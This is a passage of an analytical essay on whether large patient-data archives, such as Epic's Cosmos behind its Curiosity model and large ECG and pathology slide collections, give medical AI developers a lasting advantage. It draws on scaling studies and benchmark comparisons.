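Curiosity is trained on records from Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records contributed by health systems that use Epic's software. In August 2025, according to *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Cosmos held 16.3 billion encounters (visits, hospital stays and other contacts) for more than 300 million patients, from 310 health systems in the United States, Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. A year later, Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said it held 23 billion encounters for over 320 million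 patients. Epic's Cosmos website lists 2,334 hospitals and 51,900 clinics.

Cosmos also links the records that different health systems keep on the same person. About 42% of the patients whose records went into Comet had been treated by two or more contributing organisations. A hospital using only its own files cannot see the care its patients receive elsewhere.

Epic makes Cosmos data, and the tools built on it, available only to health systems that contribute. This rule creates a data network effect, since a hospital that joins benefits from every other member's patients. Without the rule, a hospital would have little reason to contribute, because its own records barely change the model. The average member supplies about 1/310 of the data, and if the scaling exponent were 0.1, removing that share would raise the model's reducible error by only 0.03%. Members are Epic customers, so a hospital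 choosing between Epic and another record system also has to consider access to the Cosmos tools.

By the same arithmetic, a new member gains a great deal from the 310 systems already in Cosmos but adds almost nothing for them, so the network effect is weak for existing members. Cosmos is also running short of new people to add, because the United States has only about 340 million residents. Between the two announcements, the number of patients in Cosmos grew by about 7% and the number of encounters by about 41%. Unless Epic changed how it counts encounters, most of the new data describes further care for patients already in Cosmos.

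### How Curiosity turns a record into a prediction

Epic first converts each patient's record into a sequence of tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary. If a man with diabetes sees his doctor, the sequence might contain a token for the start of an office visit, one for the department, up to three for the diagnosis and three for a drug the doctor orders. A blood test takes two tokens, one for the type of test and one for the decile of his result. Another token marks the end of the visit, and one more gives the time until the next event, such as three to six months. Comet's vocabulary had 7,105 tokens, and the average patient's history was 1,278 tokens long. The sequences left out doctors' notes and images.

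The model then learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, much as a language model does with words. Nobody has to label the records, because the next event is the correct answer. A stroke in 2021 therefore becomes a training example for every earlier point in that patient's history.

To make a prediction, the model reads a patient's history and draws a next event at random, giving likelier events a higher chance. It adds that event to the history, draws another, and continues until it has simulated a possible future. It does this many times for each patient. The probability of an event is the share of simulated futures that contain it:

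P = (futures in which the event happens in time) ÷ (those futures + futures that reach the end of the period without it)

Suppose the model simulates 60 futures to estimate the risk of a heart attack within two years. Seven contain a heart attack, and four end early without one. Excluding those four, the estimate is 7 ÷ 56, or 12.5%.

One set of futures can answer many questions, so a hospital doesn't need a separate model for each disease. But 60 futures give only a coarse estimate of the risk of a rare event. The lowest possible estimate above zero is 1 in 60, or 1.7%, while only about 1% of patients in Epic's heart attack test had a first heart attack within two years. Using more futures improved the predictions, but the gains levelled off from about 64.

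Mistakes can also build up as a simulation runs. *SurvivEHR*, which describes a model trained on primary care records, found that by the fifth simulated event the model's forecasts were no better than guesses based on how common each event is. Comet seems to have stayed more accurate. In year-long simulations, its rates of diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures closely matched the same patients' actual rates.

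### What the first study found

Researchers at Epic, Microsoft and Yale trained Comet on a filtered part of Cosmos. The filtered data covered 118 million adults and 115 billion medical events from January 2012 to April 2025, or 151 billion tokens. They set aside a random tenth of the patients for testing, leaving 106 million patients and 136 billion tokens for training.

Epic's three models have 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on 78 tasks. For comparison, they also trained separate models for individual tasks, each on up to five million patient histories. The table gives AUC for six tasks.

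| Task | Best task-specific model | Comet, 62 million | Comet, 119 million | Comet, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.723 | 0.770 |
| Sickle cell crisis within two years | 0.886 | 0.884 | 0.898 | 0.913 |
| Kidney disease worsening from stage 2 to 3 within a year, in diabetes | 0.710 | 0.720 | 0.736 | 0.762 |
| First heart attack within two years | 0.852 | 0.802 | 0.804 | 0.801 |
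| Heart attack within a year, in high cholesterol | 0.855 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.809 |
| Stroke within three years, in high cholesterol | 0.879 | 0.799 | 0.808 | 0.837 |

The largest Comet model matched or beat the task-specific models on most of the 78 tasks. Its predictions of how long a patient would stay in hospital were off by an average of 2.85 days, compared with 3.34 for the best alternative. Performance on nearly every task improved as the models grew, and on most tasks it had not yet levelled off.

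Comet's failures are more surprising, given how much data it was trained on. For patients starting or changing treatment for high cholesterol (hyperlipidemia), it did worse than the task-specific models on all eight outcomes, by 0.007 to 0.046, and the researchers could not explain why. It also predicted laboratory values less accurately, with an average error for total cholesterol 37% larger than the task-specific model's. In predicting the first appearance of a disease in the general population, Comet had the higher AUC for only one of six diseases, but it did better on all six by a second measure, which gives more weight to finding rare cases without many false alarms.

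Comet's widest margins over the task-specific models came from telling apart diseases with similar symptoms. Among patients with diseases of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts, Comet's AUC for pancreatic cancer was 0.818, against 0.481 for the task-specific model, which is slightly worse than guessing. But the researchers had trained the task-specific models on a much broader group of patients and then tested them within this narrow one. They argue that software in a real hospital would also have to handle a wide range of conditions. That is a fair point about practical use, but the mismatch between training and test patients makes these margins a poor measure of how much Comet gained from its size.

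These comparisons show that one general model can replace many separate ones, and a company with records from far fewer patients might find the same. None of them tests the value of Cosmos against a smaller collection, because the task-specific models were also trained on Cosmos.

### Scaling laws and repeated records

Before building the three models, the researchers trained many smaller ones to find out how best to use a given amount of computing. They could spend it on a larger model or on reading more tokens. The best choices followed two power laws:

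N = A·C^0.520 and D = B·C^0.512

C is the amount of computing, N is the best number of parameters, D is the best number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. With ten times the computing, N and D should each be about 3.3 times as large. Language models have almost the same exponents, but the medical models needed far more training tokens for their size, about 1,000 per parameter.

Epic can use these laws to decide how to divide a computing budget. They count a token each time the model reads it, even if it has read the same record before. Neither of their exponents is β, which measures how fast error falls as data grows. A hospital therefore cannot use them to estimate how much better Curiosity would be with twice as many patients.

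The 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens from a training set of 136 billion, so it went through the records about 12.5 times. The table includes the second version of the model, from 2026.

| Model | Tokens in the training set | Tokens read | Passes through the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 62 million parameters | 136 billion | 90 billion | 0.7 |
| Comet, 119 million parameters | 136 billion | 160 billion | 1.2 |
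| Comet, 1 billion parameters | 136 billion | 1.7 trillion | 12.5 |
| Curiosity, 4.3 billion parameters | about 320 billion | 756 billion | about 2.4 |

The middle model had already been trained on the equivalent of the whole training set, so the largest model's training added essentially no new patients. The largest model had about eight times the parameters and used 60 times the computing, and AUC for return to hospital rose from 0.723 to 0.770. This gain was larger than the one between the smallest and middle models, and a rival with enough computing can scale up a model on its own records in the same way.

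Epic can reasonably answer that the step worked only because Cosmos is so big, since a large model trained repeatedly on a small dataset eventually starts to memorise it. But *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* doesn't show how many patients a 1-billion-parameter model needs, because the researchers never varied the number of patients on its own. They could find out by training models on the records of 1, 10 and 100 million patients until each stopped improving, then testing them on the same people. Epic is one of very few organisations that could run this experiment.

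### What ten times the patients bought in New York

Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) at New York University ran a smaller version of this experiment in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*. They used the records of 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health, about 900,000 of them for training. They trained more than 80 models on 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the training data. They trained each one until it stopped improving, which took 10 to 20 passes over its share of the data.

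Performance improved with model size up to a point, then fell because the larger models began to overfit, or memorise their training patients. The best size was 47 million parameters on the smaller shares of the data and 144 million on the full set. Epic's answer is therefore right in principle, since more patients allow a company to use a larger model. Gao and colleagues conclude that data from more patients is likely to help more than extra parameters.

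The gain from more patients was modest, though. Using all of the data instead of 10% raised the average AUC for seven diseases from 0.755 to 0.780 for predictions two years ahead, and from 0.723 to 0.752 for predictions five years ahead. In each case the gap between the model and a perfect score shrank by about a tenth. Epic trained Comet on roughly 118 times as many patients as NYU had. If every further tenfold increase also closed a tenth of the remaining gap, 118 times the patients would lift the two-year figure from 0.78 to about 0.82. This estimate is rough, because it extrapolates from one tenfold increase to two more, and to a different set of patients. But it suggests that the extra data gives Epic a useful advantage that a rival could plausibly make up in other ways.

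One of those ways is a better design. The NYU model, called RAVEN, predicts all the events of a patient's next visit together, and its training gives less weight to diagnoses the patient already has. The team also trained three models on the same patients that simulate futures one event at a time, as Comet does. The best of them reached 0.662 at two years, compared with RAVEN's 0.780. This difference is almost five times the gain from using ten times as many patients. It doesn't show that RAVEN would beat Curiosity, because the team built its own simulating models, and simulation may work much better with 100 million patients than with 900,000.

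Gao and colleagues also note that a model can score well by repeating diagnoses already in the record, because chronic diagnoses recur at visit after visit. In some of Comet's tests, such as predicting every diagnosis at a given visit, the score includes these repeats. In the tests limited to first diagnoses, Comet had the higher AUC for only one of six diseases.

### Whether new patients are worth more than repeated ones

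Training on the same records again is easier than getting new ones, so it matters how well repetition replaces new patients. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*. They combined the records of more than 3 million people in Taiwan with those of 2 million in the United States, and translated both countries' codes into one system, partly using a language model. When data was limited, repeating one country's records improved the model only a little, while adding the other country's records helped more.

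This supports the flywheel on one point, since many of Comet's 12.5 passes through its data probably taught it less than as many tokens from new patients would have. But it also shows that a research team with no medical-records business can assemble a varied collection of records. Sun and colleagues obtained the Taiwanese national health insurance records through a medical school. Their model beat an older one on a public set of Stanford patients, even though the older model had learned from millions of Stanford's own records.

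Epic's second version further weakens the case for sheer volume. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 4.3 billion parameters. Its training data includes records from 49 million children, as well as blood pressure, weight, drug doses and recorded deaths. At the old ratio of 1,000 tokens per parameter, a model of this size would have needed 4.3 trillion tokens, or about 13 passes through the new training set. When the team repeated the scaling study, the best ratio was about 75, so a single pass of 320 billion tokens was enough for the main stage of training. A second stage, which trained the model to process longer histories, used another 436 billion tokens.

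Nagarathnam and colleagues attribute the change to better training settings and improved software, which now shuffles the records more thoroughly, among other changes. They also changed the tokens, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable. Even so, inefficient training seems to explain much of the first version's apparent need for data. Any competitor can use the same methods, several of which the paper describes in detail.

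The new model generally matched or beat the old one on the tasks that both can do. It improved most clearly at predicting laboratory values, where the average error fell by 18% to 46%. The team had replaced the ten ranges for each test result with 30 and made them narrower at the extremes, so that a mildly raised value and a critical one no longer share a token. That change alone could explain much of the gain. For children, AUC was between 0.742 and 0.785 for a new diagnosis of asthma, and between 0.820 and 0.847 for sickle cell crises, compared with 0.915 for sickle cell crises in adults.

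Both versions were trained on records of care up to mid-April 2025. Health systems that joined Cosmos later may have added older records, but the second model's data included no more recent care than the first's. Its improvement therefore came from more types of data, more computing and better methods, not from new use of the product, as it would in a flywheel. Epic could still show a flywheel effect by retraining the same model on another year of records and comparing the two versions.

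Data could become the limit again as the models grow. At 75 tokens per parameter, a model four times as large would need about 1.3 trillion tokens, four times what one pass through the data now supplies. Few Americans are left to add, so Epic would have to get most of those tokens from data it has so far left out, such as doctors' notes and images.

### No published test outside Cosmos

Comet was tested on a random tenth of the same patient group that supplied its training data. These patients came from the same health systems, so the study contains no external validation. This matters less for Curiosity than for most products, since every hospital allowed to use it contributes to Cosmos. But a hospital that joins after the model is trained would be new to it, and that hospital's records might differ in ways that lower accuracy. Epic could measure this effect by leaving a few whole health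 systems out of training and testing the model on their patients.

Results from Epic's earlier tools have varied from one setting to another, and its sepsis alert is the best-known example. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* lists several studies of Epic's End-of-Life Care Index. The AUC was 0.82 in a study of 215,731 older adults in the south-eastern United States and 0.73 in a study of 1,283 people with advanced cancer at Stanford. The index is much simpler than Curiosity, and the two groups differ in illness as well as hospital, but a single average from Cosmos could hide gaps this large.

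Gao and colleagues tested RAVEN, without retraining, on 2,212 Stanford patients whose records used different codes, so only a quarter of the data was usable. The best model trained on Stanford's own labelled patients outperformed RAVEN on all six diseases, narrowly for high blood pressure (0.718 against 0.705) and by a wide margin for pancreatic cancer (0.885 against 0.786). For a hospital with enough labelled patients, local data can be more useful than a large collection from elsewhere.

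The closest thing to an independent evaluation of Curiosity comes from the Yale School of Medicine, although Yale researchers also co-authored the first Comet study. *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model* followed 3,000 adults who were treated for abdominal pain in emergency departments in 2022 and sent home. Curiosity had an AUC of 0.83 for predicting which of them would return within 30 days and be admitted, compared with 0.70 for a conventional model built for the task. It also picked the correct course of events from 36 possibilities for 45.9% of patients, compared with 41.0% for the conventional model.

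This is a large gain on a question that matters to emergency doctors. The researchers excluded anyone whose records had gone into training, but they drew all 3,000 patients from Cosmos. The study also used past records, so it could not show whether the predictions would have improved doctors' decisions. Nagarathnam and colleagues say that researchers still need, among other things, to check accuracy in new settings and at individual hospitals, and to run prospective trials.

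### Rival collections

No competitor has published a health-record model trained on as many patients as Curiosity, but several are building similar ones. Truveta, which pools records from US health systems, has the most similar approach. In *Can a generative patient journey foundation model alleviate the burden of cancer*, Lau, Alipour and colleagues (2026) tested Truveta's model on cancer screening. They report high specificity (the model rarely flagged people without cancer) and a high negative predictive value (the people it cleared rarely had cancer). When a disease is rare, a model that flagged nobody would also do well on both measures, so these results are weak evidence of how many cancers the model would catch.

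The Mayo Clinic Platform, with records from 54 million patients, is another large source of data, and hospitals that contribute to Cosmos can usually license their own records to a second company. Rivals may find this route more promising than getting the data from Epic, which has faced lawsuits over access to its records.

Pennic (2026), in *Ortet Launches with $500M from Thoreau to Build Frontier AI Lab*, reports that a new company called Ortet has a $500 million commitment to build foundation models for health. Kyunghyun Cho, one of RAVEN's designers, leads it. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant can overcome an incumbent's lead if investors cover its early losses, and Ortet's backers appear willing to do so. Ortet still needs patient records, and its funding does not guarantee that hospitals will provide them.

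General medical language models are a weaker substitute so far. Gao and colleagues gave patients' histories to MedGemma-27B, an open-weight model from Google, and asked it to estimate their risk of disease. Its average AUC at two years was 0.659, well below RAVEN's 0.780 but about the same as that of the team's best simulating model. MedGemma had not been trained on NYU's records. *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Google has since released MedGemma 2, which it trained to read electronic health records. The NYU result therefore describes an older generation of such models.

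Nobody has published a comparison of Curiosity with any of these rivals on the same patients. Epic's contributors-only rule makes such a comparison harder to arrange, because researchers need access to Cosmos to run Curiosity.

### How far Curiosity had reached hospitals by late 2026

Curiosity was still a research tool at the end of 2026. Epic opened it to researchers at contributing organisations in February (*A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI*, 2026). By August, 20 healthcare organisations were working to validate it, and Fierce Healthcare reports that Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027. Epic says it will evaluate each use separately before Curiosity becomes part of daily care.

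Doctors already have simpler Cosmos tools. One shows how similar patients responded to different treatments, and it was live at nearly 60 organisations in August 2026. Another finds patients elsewhere with similar cases, which could help with a rare disease. Doctors used it 25,000 times in a year, or about 11 times for each hospital in Cosmos. A tool for unusual cases may be valuable even if doctors seldom use it, but hospitals are unlikely to choose a record system because of a tool used this rarely.

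Epic won its 43.7% market share before Curiosity was part of its product, so the model cannot be the reason for it. Epic could build Curiosity because it had records from hospitals that had chosen its software for other reasons. Evidence of whether Curiosity attracts more hospitals, or keeps existing ones from leaving, will start to appear only after the planned release in 2027.

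## Electrocardiogram models tested at other hospitals

Epic has not published a test of Curiosity on patients from outside its own network. Researchers have run many such tests of electrocardiogram (ECG) models, because hospitals and universities in several countries have released large collections of recordings.

An ECG records the small voltages that reach the skin with every heartbeat. The standard test uses electrodes on the chest and limbs to record twelve views of the heart, called leads, for about ten seconds. The shape and timing of the waves show whether the rhythm is regular and whether the electrical signal takes its normal path through the heart. The test is cheap and painless, and doctors order it in settings from primary care to the emergency department, so large hospital systems and device makers can collect millions of recordings. Software can also look for things doctors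 don't usually read from an ECG, such as valve disease or the risk of dying within a year.

### Testing the same models at home and away

Li and colleagues measured most directly how much a larger archive helps at other hospitals. They trained models of 20,000 to 200 million parameters on between 0.001% and 90% of the patients in CODE, a Brazilian archive of recordings from 1.6 million patients. A held-out tenth of CODE served as the home test, and eleven outside tests came from five separate collections in China, Germany and the United States. Some outside tests cover diagnoses similar to CODE's, while others cover quite different targets, such as structural heart disease, admission to intensive care or the patient's sex.

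For the outside tests, the team froze each network and trained only a simple final layer on labelled patients from the new collection. The results therefore apply to a vendor that adjusts its model with some of the customer's own labelled data. A model that a hospital installs unchanged may do worse. In *BenchECG and xECG*, Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025) trained several models to predict death in Brazilian patients, then tested them on US intensive-care patients. Within five years, 4.7% of the Brazilian patients and 36% of the US patients died. Every model ranked patients by risk less accurately in the US group, though all did better than chance.

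### Training with and without diagnoses

Supervised training gives the network each recording with the correct diagnosis and adjusts the network until its answers match. CODE has expert labels for six diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Self-supervised training needs no diagnoses. Li and colleagues used two such methods. One splits each recording into two segments and trains the network to recognise which segments come from the same patient. The other hides half of the heartbeats and trains the network to fill them in.

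The training method affects which features of the signal the network learns. A supervised network needs only the features that separate its six diagnoses. That works well if the next hospital wants the same diagnoses, but finding leaking valves may depend on features the network had no reason to learn. Filling in missing heartbeats requires learning more of the signal, and some of what is learned may be useful for a new task.

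Li and colleagues tried both kinds of training with two network designs. A ResNet analyzes short stretches of the signal and combines the results, while a Transformer compares every part of the recording with every other part. The table compares the supervised Transformer's exponent on internal tests, given earlier, with exponents for the same design on external tests.

| Transformer training | Test | Data exponent | Reducible error left after ten times the data |
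|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Home patients, six diagnoses | 0.129 | 74% |
| Supervised | Heart rhythm, Germany | 0.024 | 95% |
| Supervised | Rhythm and other diagnoses, China | 0.013 | 97% |
| Supervised | Death, United States | 0.011 | 97% |
| Supervised | Structural heart disease, United States | 0.004 | 99% |
| Self-supervised | Structural heart disease, United States | 0.366 | 43% |

If a vendor trains this design on labelled recordings, collecting ten times as many can remove about a quarter of its reducible error on data from the same source, but only 1% to 5% on these outside tests. Averaged over all eleven tests, the exponent for self-supervised models was 16 times as large as for supervised ones with the Transformer, and four times as large with the ResNet.

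On some tasks, the averages given earlier also understate how much self-supervised and supervised training differ in how well improvements at home carry over. Li and colleagues model the reducible loss away as proportional to the reducible loss at home raised to a power κ. For predicting a patient's sex with a ResNet, κ was 0.383 after self-supervised training and 0.050 after supervised training, a ratio of about 7.6. Halving the reducible loss at home would therefore cut the reducible loss away by 23% after self-supervised training and by 3% after supervised training.

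### What the last million recordings added

A high exponent can mean that the company with the largest archive has little to gain from more data. At 0.366, going from 1,000 recordings to a million removes 92% of the reducible error, leaving very little for the next million to remove. The measured losses show this better than the fitted exponents do. These losses are for the ResNet on two outside tests, one close to CODE's diagnoses and one far from them.

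| Recordings used for training | Rhythm and conduction, supervised | Rhythm and conduction, self-supervised | Structural disease, supervised | Structural disease, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.296 | 0.243 | 0.235 | 0.220 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.178 | 0.225 | 0.232 | 0.218 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.138 | 0.207 | 0.226 | 0.215 |
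| Over 1 million | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.213 |

For structural heart disease, a self-supervised network trained on fewer than 1,000 recordings had a lower loss than a supervised one trained on more than a million, so the training method mattered more here than the amount of data.

In the first test, on Chinese patients, a large labelled archive was an advantage. The supervised network's loss fell by almost half as the number of recordings rose from a few thousand to more than a million. With the full archive, its loss was a third lower than the self-supervised network's. Four of the test's nine categories are also among CODE's six diagnoses, so labelled data from one country can improve a product in another, provided that the product is meant to detect much the same conditions.

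Even there, most of the improvement came early. Moving from the second-largest group of archives to the largest reduced the supervised ResNet's loss by 7% on this test and by an average of 2.7% across all eleven. The average reduction was 2.9% for the self-supervised ResNet and 2.2% for the supervised Transformer. The self-supervised Transformer got 0.5% worse, despite its high exponents. These percentages understate progress on the part of the loss that data can reduce, because they also include the part that no amount of data can remove, but hospitals are affected by the total loss.

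### One model, a hundred times the recordings

Al-Masud and Strodthoff (2026), in *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models*, went beyond CODE to 11 million recordings, all of them public. They pretrained the same small network, with 3 million parameters, on archives of three sizes, and then fine-tuned it on the labelled patients of each test collection. Eleven tests appear at all three sizes. For their best self-supervised method, the average AUC on these was:

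| Recordings used for pretraining | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None (trained only on each test collection's own labelled patients) | 0.924 |
| 106,000 | 0.918 |
| 753,000 | 0.932 |
| 11 million | 0.932 |

Increasing the pretraining data from 753,000 to 11 million recordings did not change the average, and pretraining on the smallest archive gave worse results than no pretraining. For the second-best method, the increase added about 0.003. Al-Masud and Strodthoff nonetheless conclude that more data still brings meaningful improvements up to 11 million recordings for most methods. They note that the pretraining loss kept falling and that a lower loss tended to go with better results on the three collections they examined. The network may also be too small to learn everything it could from 11 million recordings. Still, these eleven tests would have given a company little evidence that the larger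 archive made its product better.

Other choices, such as network design, had larger effects. With the same 753,000 recordings and training method, replacing a state-space model with a Transformer lowered the average AUC from 0.932 to 0.901. State-space models update a running summary as they process a signal and suit long, continuous measurements.

In another experiment, with a slightly deeper network, the team continued the pretraining on recordings from each test collection before adding any labels. This raised the average from 0.922 to 0.928. Any vendor with access to a hospital's stored ECGs, including a new one, could do the same. The source of the pretraining data also seems to matter little. Results were largely similar when the team compared two archives of about 750,000 recordings, one from the Harvard-Emory database and one from MIMIC-IV. A rival may therefore not need the leader's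 recordings if it can get a similar number elsewhere.

### Small models against large ones

Published models differ in design, training and data, so comparing them can show whether the developers with the most recordings have the best-performing models, but it cannot isolate the effect of the archive. *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings* (2024) presents ECGFounder, a supervised model, and reports that it beat every baseline on 12 tasks. Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, argue that earlier studies chose weak baselines. They compared eight pretrained models on 26 tasks, along with a strong network trained from scratch for each task.

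Their own model, ECG-CPC, has 3.8 million parameters and took three weeks to train on a single graphics processor. It led in five of seven groups of tasks, ahead of models more than 20 times its size. This doesn't show that a small archive is enough, because ECG-CPC learned from 10.7 million recordings, more than any of the others except ECGFounder, which used the same database.

HuBERT-ECG, trained on 9.1 million recordings, generally failed to beat the network trained from scratch at reading adult ECGs. ECG-JEPA, trained on about 174,000 recordings, was among the best three at that task and the best on children's ECGs, but it had an advantage because some of its training data came from collections also used in the tests.

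Li and colleagues ran a comparison of their own, with six groups of tests. These are some of the results.

| Model | Recordings used for pretraining | Parameters | Training | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-FM | 1.5 million | 91 million | Self-supervised | 0.882 |
| ECGFounder | 10 million | 31 million | Supervised | 0.866 |
| ResNet trained on CODE | 2.3 million | 7 million | Supervised | 0.856 |
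| HuBERT-ECG | 9.1 million | 93 million | Self-supervised | 0.839 |
| ResNet (PCLR) | 0.4 million | 6 million | Self-supervised | 0.839 |
| Best model without pretraining | None | 0.5 million | Supervised | 0.812 |

Pretraining clearly helped in this comparison, and among the supervised ResNets the one with more recordings did better. Yet ECG-FM, which performed best, had about a seventh as much data as ECGFounder. ECG-FM also had an advantage in five of the six groups of tests, because its pretraining drew on the collections behind them. In the sixth, structural heart disease, ECG-FM still led with an AUC of 0.819, while ECGFounder's 0.793 was no better than the 0.794 of a network with no pretraining.

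Rankings change with the benchmark. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares the models' internal representations of ECGs and favours ECGFounder and ECG-FM over ECG-JEPA and HuBERT-ECG. Its tests overlap with the models' training data, because its researchers knew of no open collection that the models had not already used. Lunelli and colleagues, who set a rule against such overlap, found that after fine-tuning, all the pretrained models scored within 0.008 of one another on a standard German test. A hospital comparing products on a similar task would have little reason to prefer the company with the most recordings.

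### Labelled patients and bedside monitors

An archive's value may depend less on its recordings than on how many patients have a known outcome. In October 2026, *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* measured how much each contributes, using signals from bedside monitors, which include ECGs. The researchers, from Foci Labs and the University of North Carolina, pretrained more than 100 models on unlabelled signals. They then trained a simple final layer to predict eight events, such as sepsis, kidney injury and death. Their fitted law is

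R = 1 / (2 + P^0.296 / (A·N^(−0.513) + B·D^(−0.050)))

R is the ranking error (1 minus the AUC). P is the number of labelled patients for each task, N is the number of parameters, D is the hours of signal used in pretraining, and A and B are constants. With no labelled patients, R is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

If a company's model has an AUC of 0.68, the law predicts that ten times as many labelled patients would raise it to about 0.76, while ten times as many hours of unlabelled signal would raise it to at most 0.69. Labelled patients also helped more in the measurements. For the largest model, with 2.1 billion parameters, going from 408 to 4,071 labelled patients cut the ranking error by 7.6 to 8.2 percentage points, while going from 119,000 to 1.6 million hours of pretraining cut it by 3.3 to 4.3 points.

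Hours of pretraining and labelled patients can partly replace each other. For a model with 720 million parameters, extending pretraining from 120,000 to 36.3 million hours reduced the predicted number of labelled patients needed for an AUC of 0.68 from about 4,986 to 1,949. But the database held only 398,204 different hours of recordings, and the longest run went through them about 91 times. The saving in labels therefore came largely from extra computing, which a rival can buy. Because of this repetition, the low exponent for hours may understate how much new recordings would help. The study also took its training and test patients from one database, so it measures performance only within that database.

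If the result holds elsewhere, companies that know their patients' outcomes would have an advantage, even without millions of patients. A few thousand labelled patients made a large difference, and a newcomer could get that many from one or two large hospitals.

### Rare conditions and private archives

The evidence that performance levels off early comes mostly from common conditions. Each of CODE's six diagnoses appears in 1.5% to 2.7% of recordings, so even a modest archive contains thousands of examples. For a condition that appears in one recording in 10,000, going from 753,000 to 11 million recordings adds about 1,000 examples. A model could become much better at detecting that condition while its average AUC stayed the same.

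Li and colleagues tested part of this by training models on 160,000 US recordings, using between 9 and 927 diagnoses. Adding diagnoses improved the detection of both common and very rare conditions in patients from the same source. In patients from elsewhere, the effect varied widely depending on which diagnoses were added. Label quality is another obstacle. Li and colleagues avoided the largest public archive, Harvard-Emory, partly because machines had generated its labels. A private archive in which specialists had confirmed thousands of rare cases would be hard to replace with public data.

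Pretraining reduces the number of such cases that a newcomer needs. In a test on structural heart disease, Al-Masud and colleagues found that ECG-JEPA needed 11% to 42% as many labelled patients as a network trained from scratch to reach the same accuracy. ECGFounder, which was pretrained on about 60 times as many recordings, needed 30% to 62%. Developers can download both models. The archive's owner can use them too and still has more rare cases, but each further case is worth less once a model needs fewer of them.

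Long recordings are another possible source of a private advantage. iRhythm, a US company, sells a patch that patients wear for up to two weeks and that can catch rhythm problems a ten-second ECG misses. Public collections of long recordings are tiny by comparison. The two that Lunelli and colleagues used contain 44 half-hour recordings and 70 overnight ones. In detecting pauses in breathing from the overnight recordings, the best earlier pretrained model, which could process only ten seconds at a time, had an AUC of 0.702. A network that could process longer stretches reached 0.853 with no pretraining and 0.932 after pretraining on ordinary short ECGs. For this task, a suitable design and public data made up for much of the shortage of long recordings. Rare rhythm disorders that last only seconds may be harder for a model to learn to detect without an archive like iRhythm's.

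In the best-known published study of iRhythm's recordings, Hannun and colleagues (2019) found that a neural network trained on the patch data could read rhythms about as well as cardiologists. The study did not show that a company with fewer recordings would do worse. The benchmarks by Al-Masud and colleagues and by Lunelli and colleagues don't show this either, because they include only models that anyone can download, which excludes iRhythm's commercial software.

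## Cancer pathology models trained on thousands of slides and on millions

Cancer pathology allows a more direct test of whether large private archives help than ECGs do, because several developers with hundreds of thousands or millions of private slides have let other researchers download the models trained on those slides. Those researchers can compare the models with others trained on about 12,000 public slides.

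### From a glass slide to a list of numbers

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining a thin, stained slice of tissue under a microscope. The stain usually combines two dyes, which colour the cell nuclei purple and their surroundings pink. A scanner can record the entire slide at high magnification as a whole-slide image. This image can contain more than a billion pixels, too many for a neural network to process at once, so software cuts it into thousands of small tiles, usually 224 pixels square, and discards those that show no tissue.

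A pathology foundation model turns each tile into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. Bioptimus's H-optimus-0 model produces a list of 1,536 numbers. Tiles that show similar tissue should get similar lists, so a simple program can separate tumour from healthy tissue by comparing the numbers.

As with the self-supervised ECG models, training needs no diagnoses. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) describes DINOv2, the method behind most of the recent models. It uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student gets a small part of a tile, the teacher gets a larger part of the same tile, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's earlier ones.

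To test a model, researchers freeze it, compute embeddings for labelled images and train a simple classifier on them. For prostate cancer, the classifier might learn from tissue that pathologists have graded by how abnormal its glands look, and then grade new tissue. Judging a whole slide requires another small network to combine the embeddings of all the slide's tiles, so tests on single tiles take less work. *From Patches to Patients* (2026) compared 19 models on both kinds of test and found that tile scores reliably identify strong candidates, but that clinical uses still need a final test on whole slides.

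### The race to collect slides

Developers trained early pathology models mostly on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public US research collection. It includes about 12,000 slides of the kind these models use, from 32 cancer types and many hospitals. Phikon, released in 2023, used 6,093 of them. Developers then turned to private archives, training UNI on about 100,000 slides and Prov-GigaPath on 171,189 slides from the US health system Providence.

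Paige, a company that Tempus has since bought, trained its Virchow model on far more slides than UNI used. Virchow used about 1.5 million slides from 119,629 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*. By August 2024, its successor, Virchow2, had been trained on 3.1 million slides from 225,401 patients, about 31 times as many slides as UNI.

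Comparing these totals exaggerates the difference between the collections. Virchow2's archive has about 14 slides per patient, and slides from one patient often resemble each other. Virchow2 was also trained on 1.7 billion tiles, fewer than Virchow's 2 billion, so its archive added variety but not more training images.

Scale did seem to improve the recognition of dividing cells, which help show how aggressive a tumour is. Ammeling and colleagues collect the developers' own results, in which the F1 score, a measure that counts both missed cells and false alarms, rose from 0.787 for Virchow to 0.804 for Virchow2. Virchow2 was trained on twice as many slides, but the developers had also improved the training method. When they trained a larger network, Virchow2G, on the same archive, the score rose to 0.836, a gain nearly twice as large as the one from the extra slides and the better method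 together.

### Midnight and its 12,000 public slides

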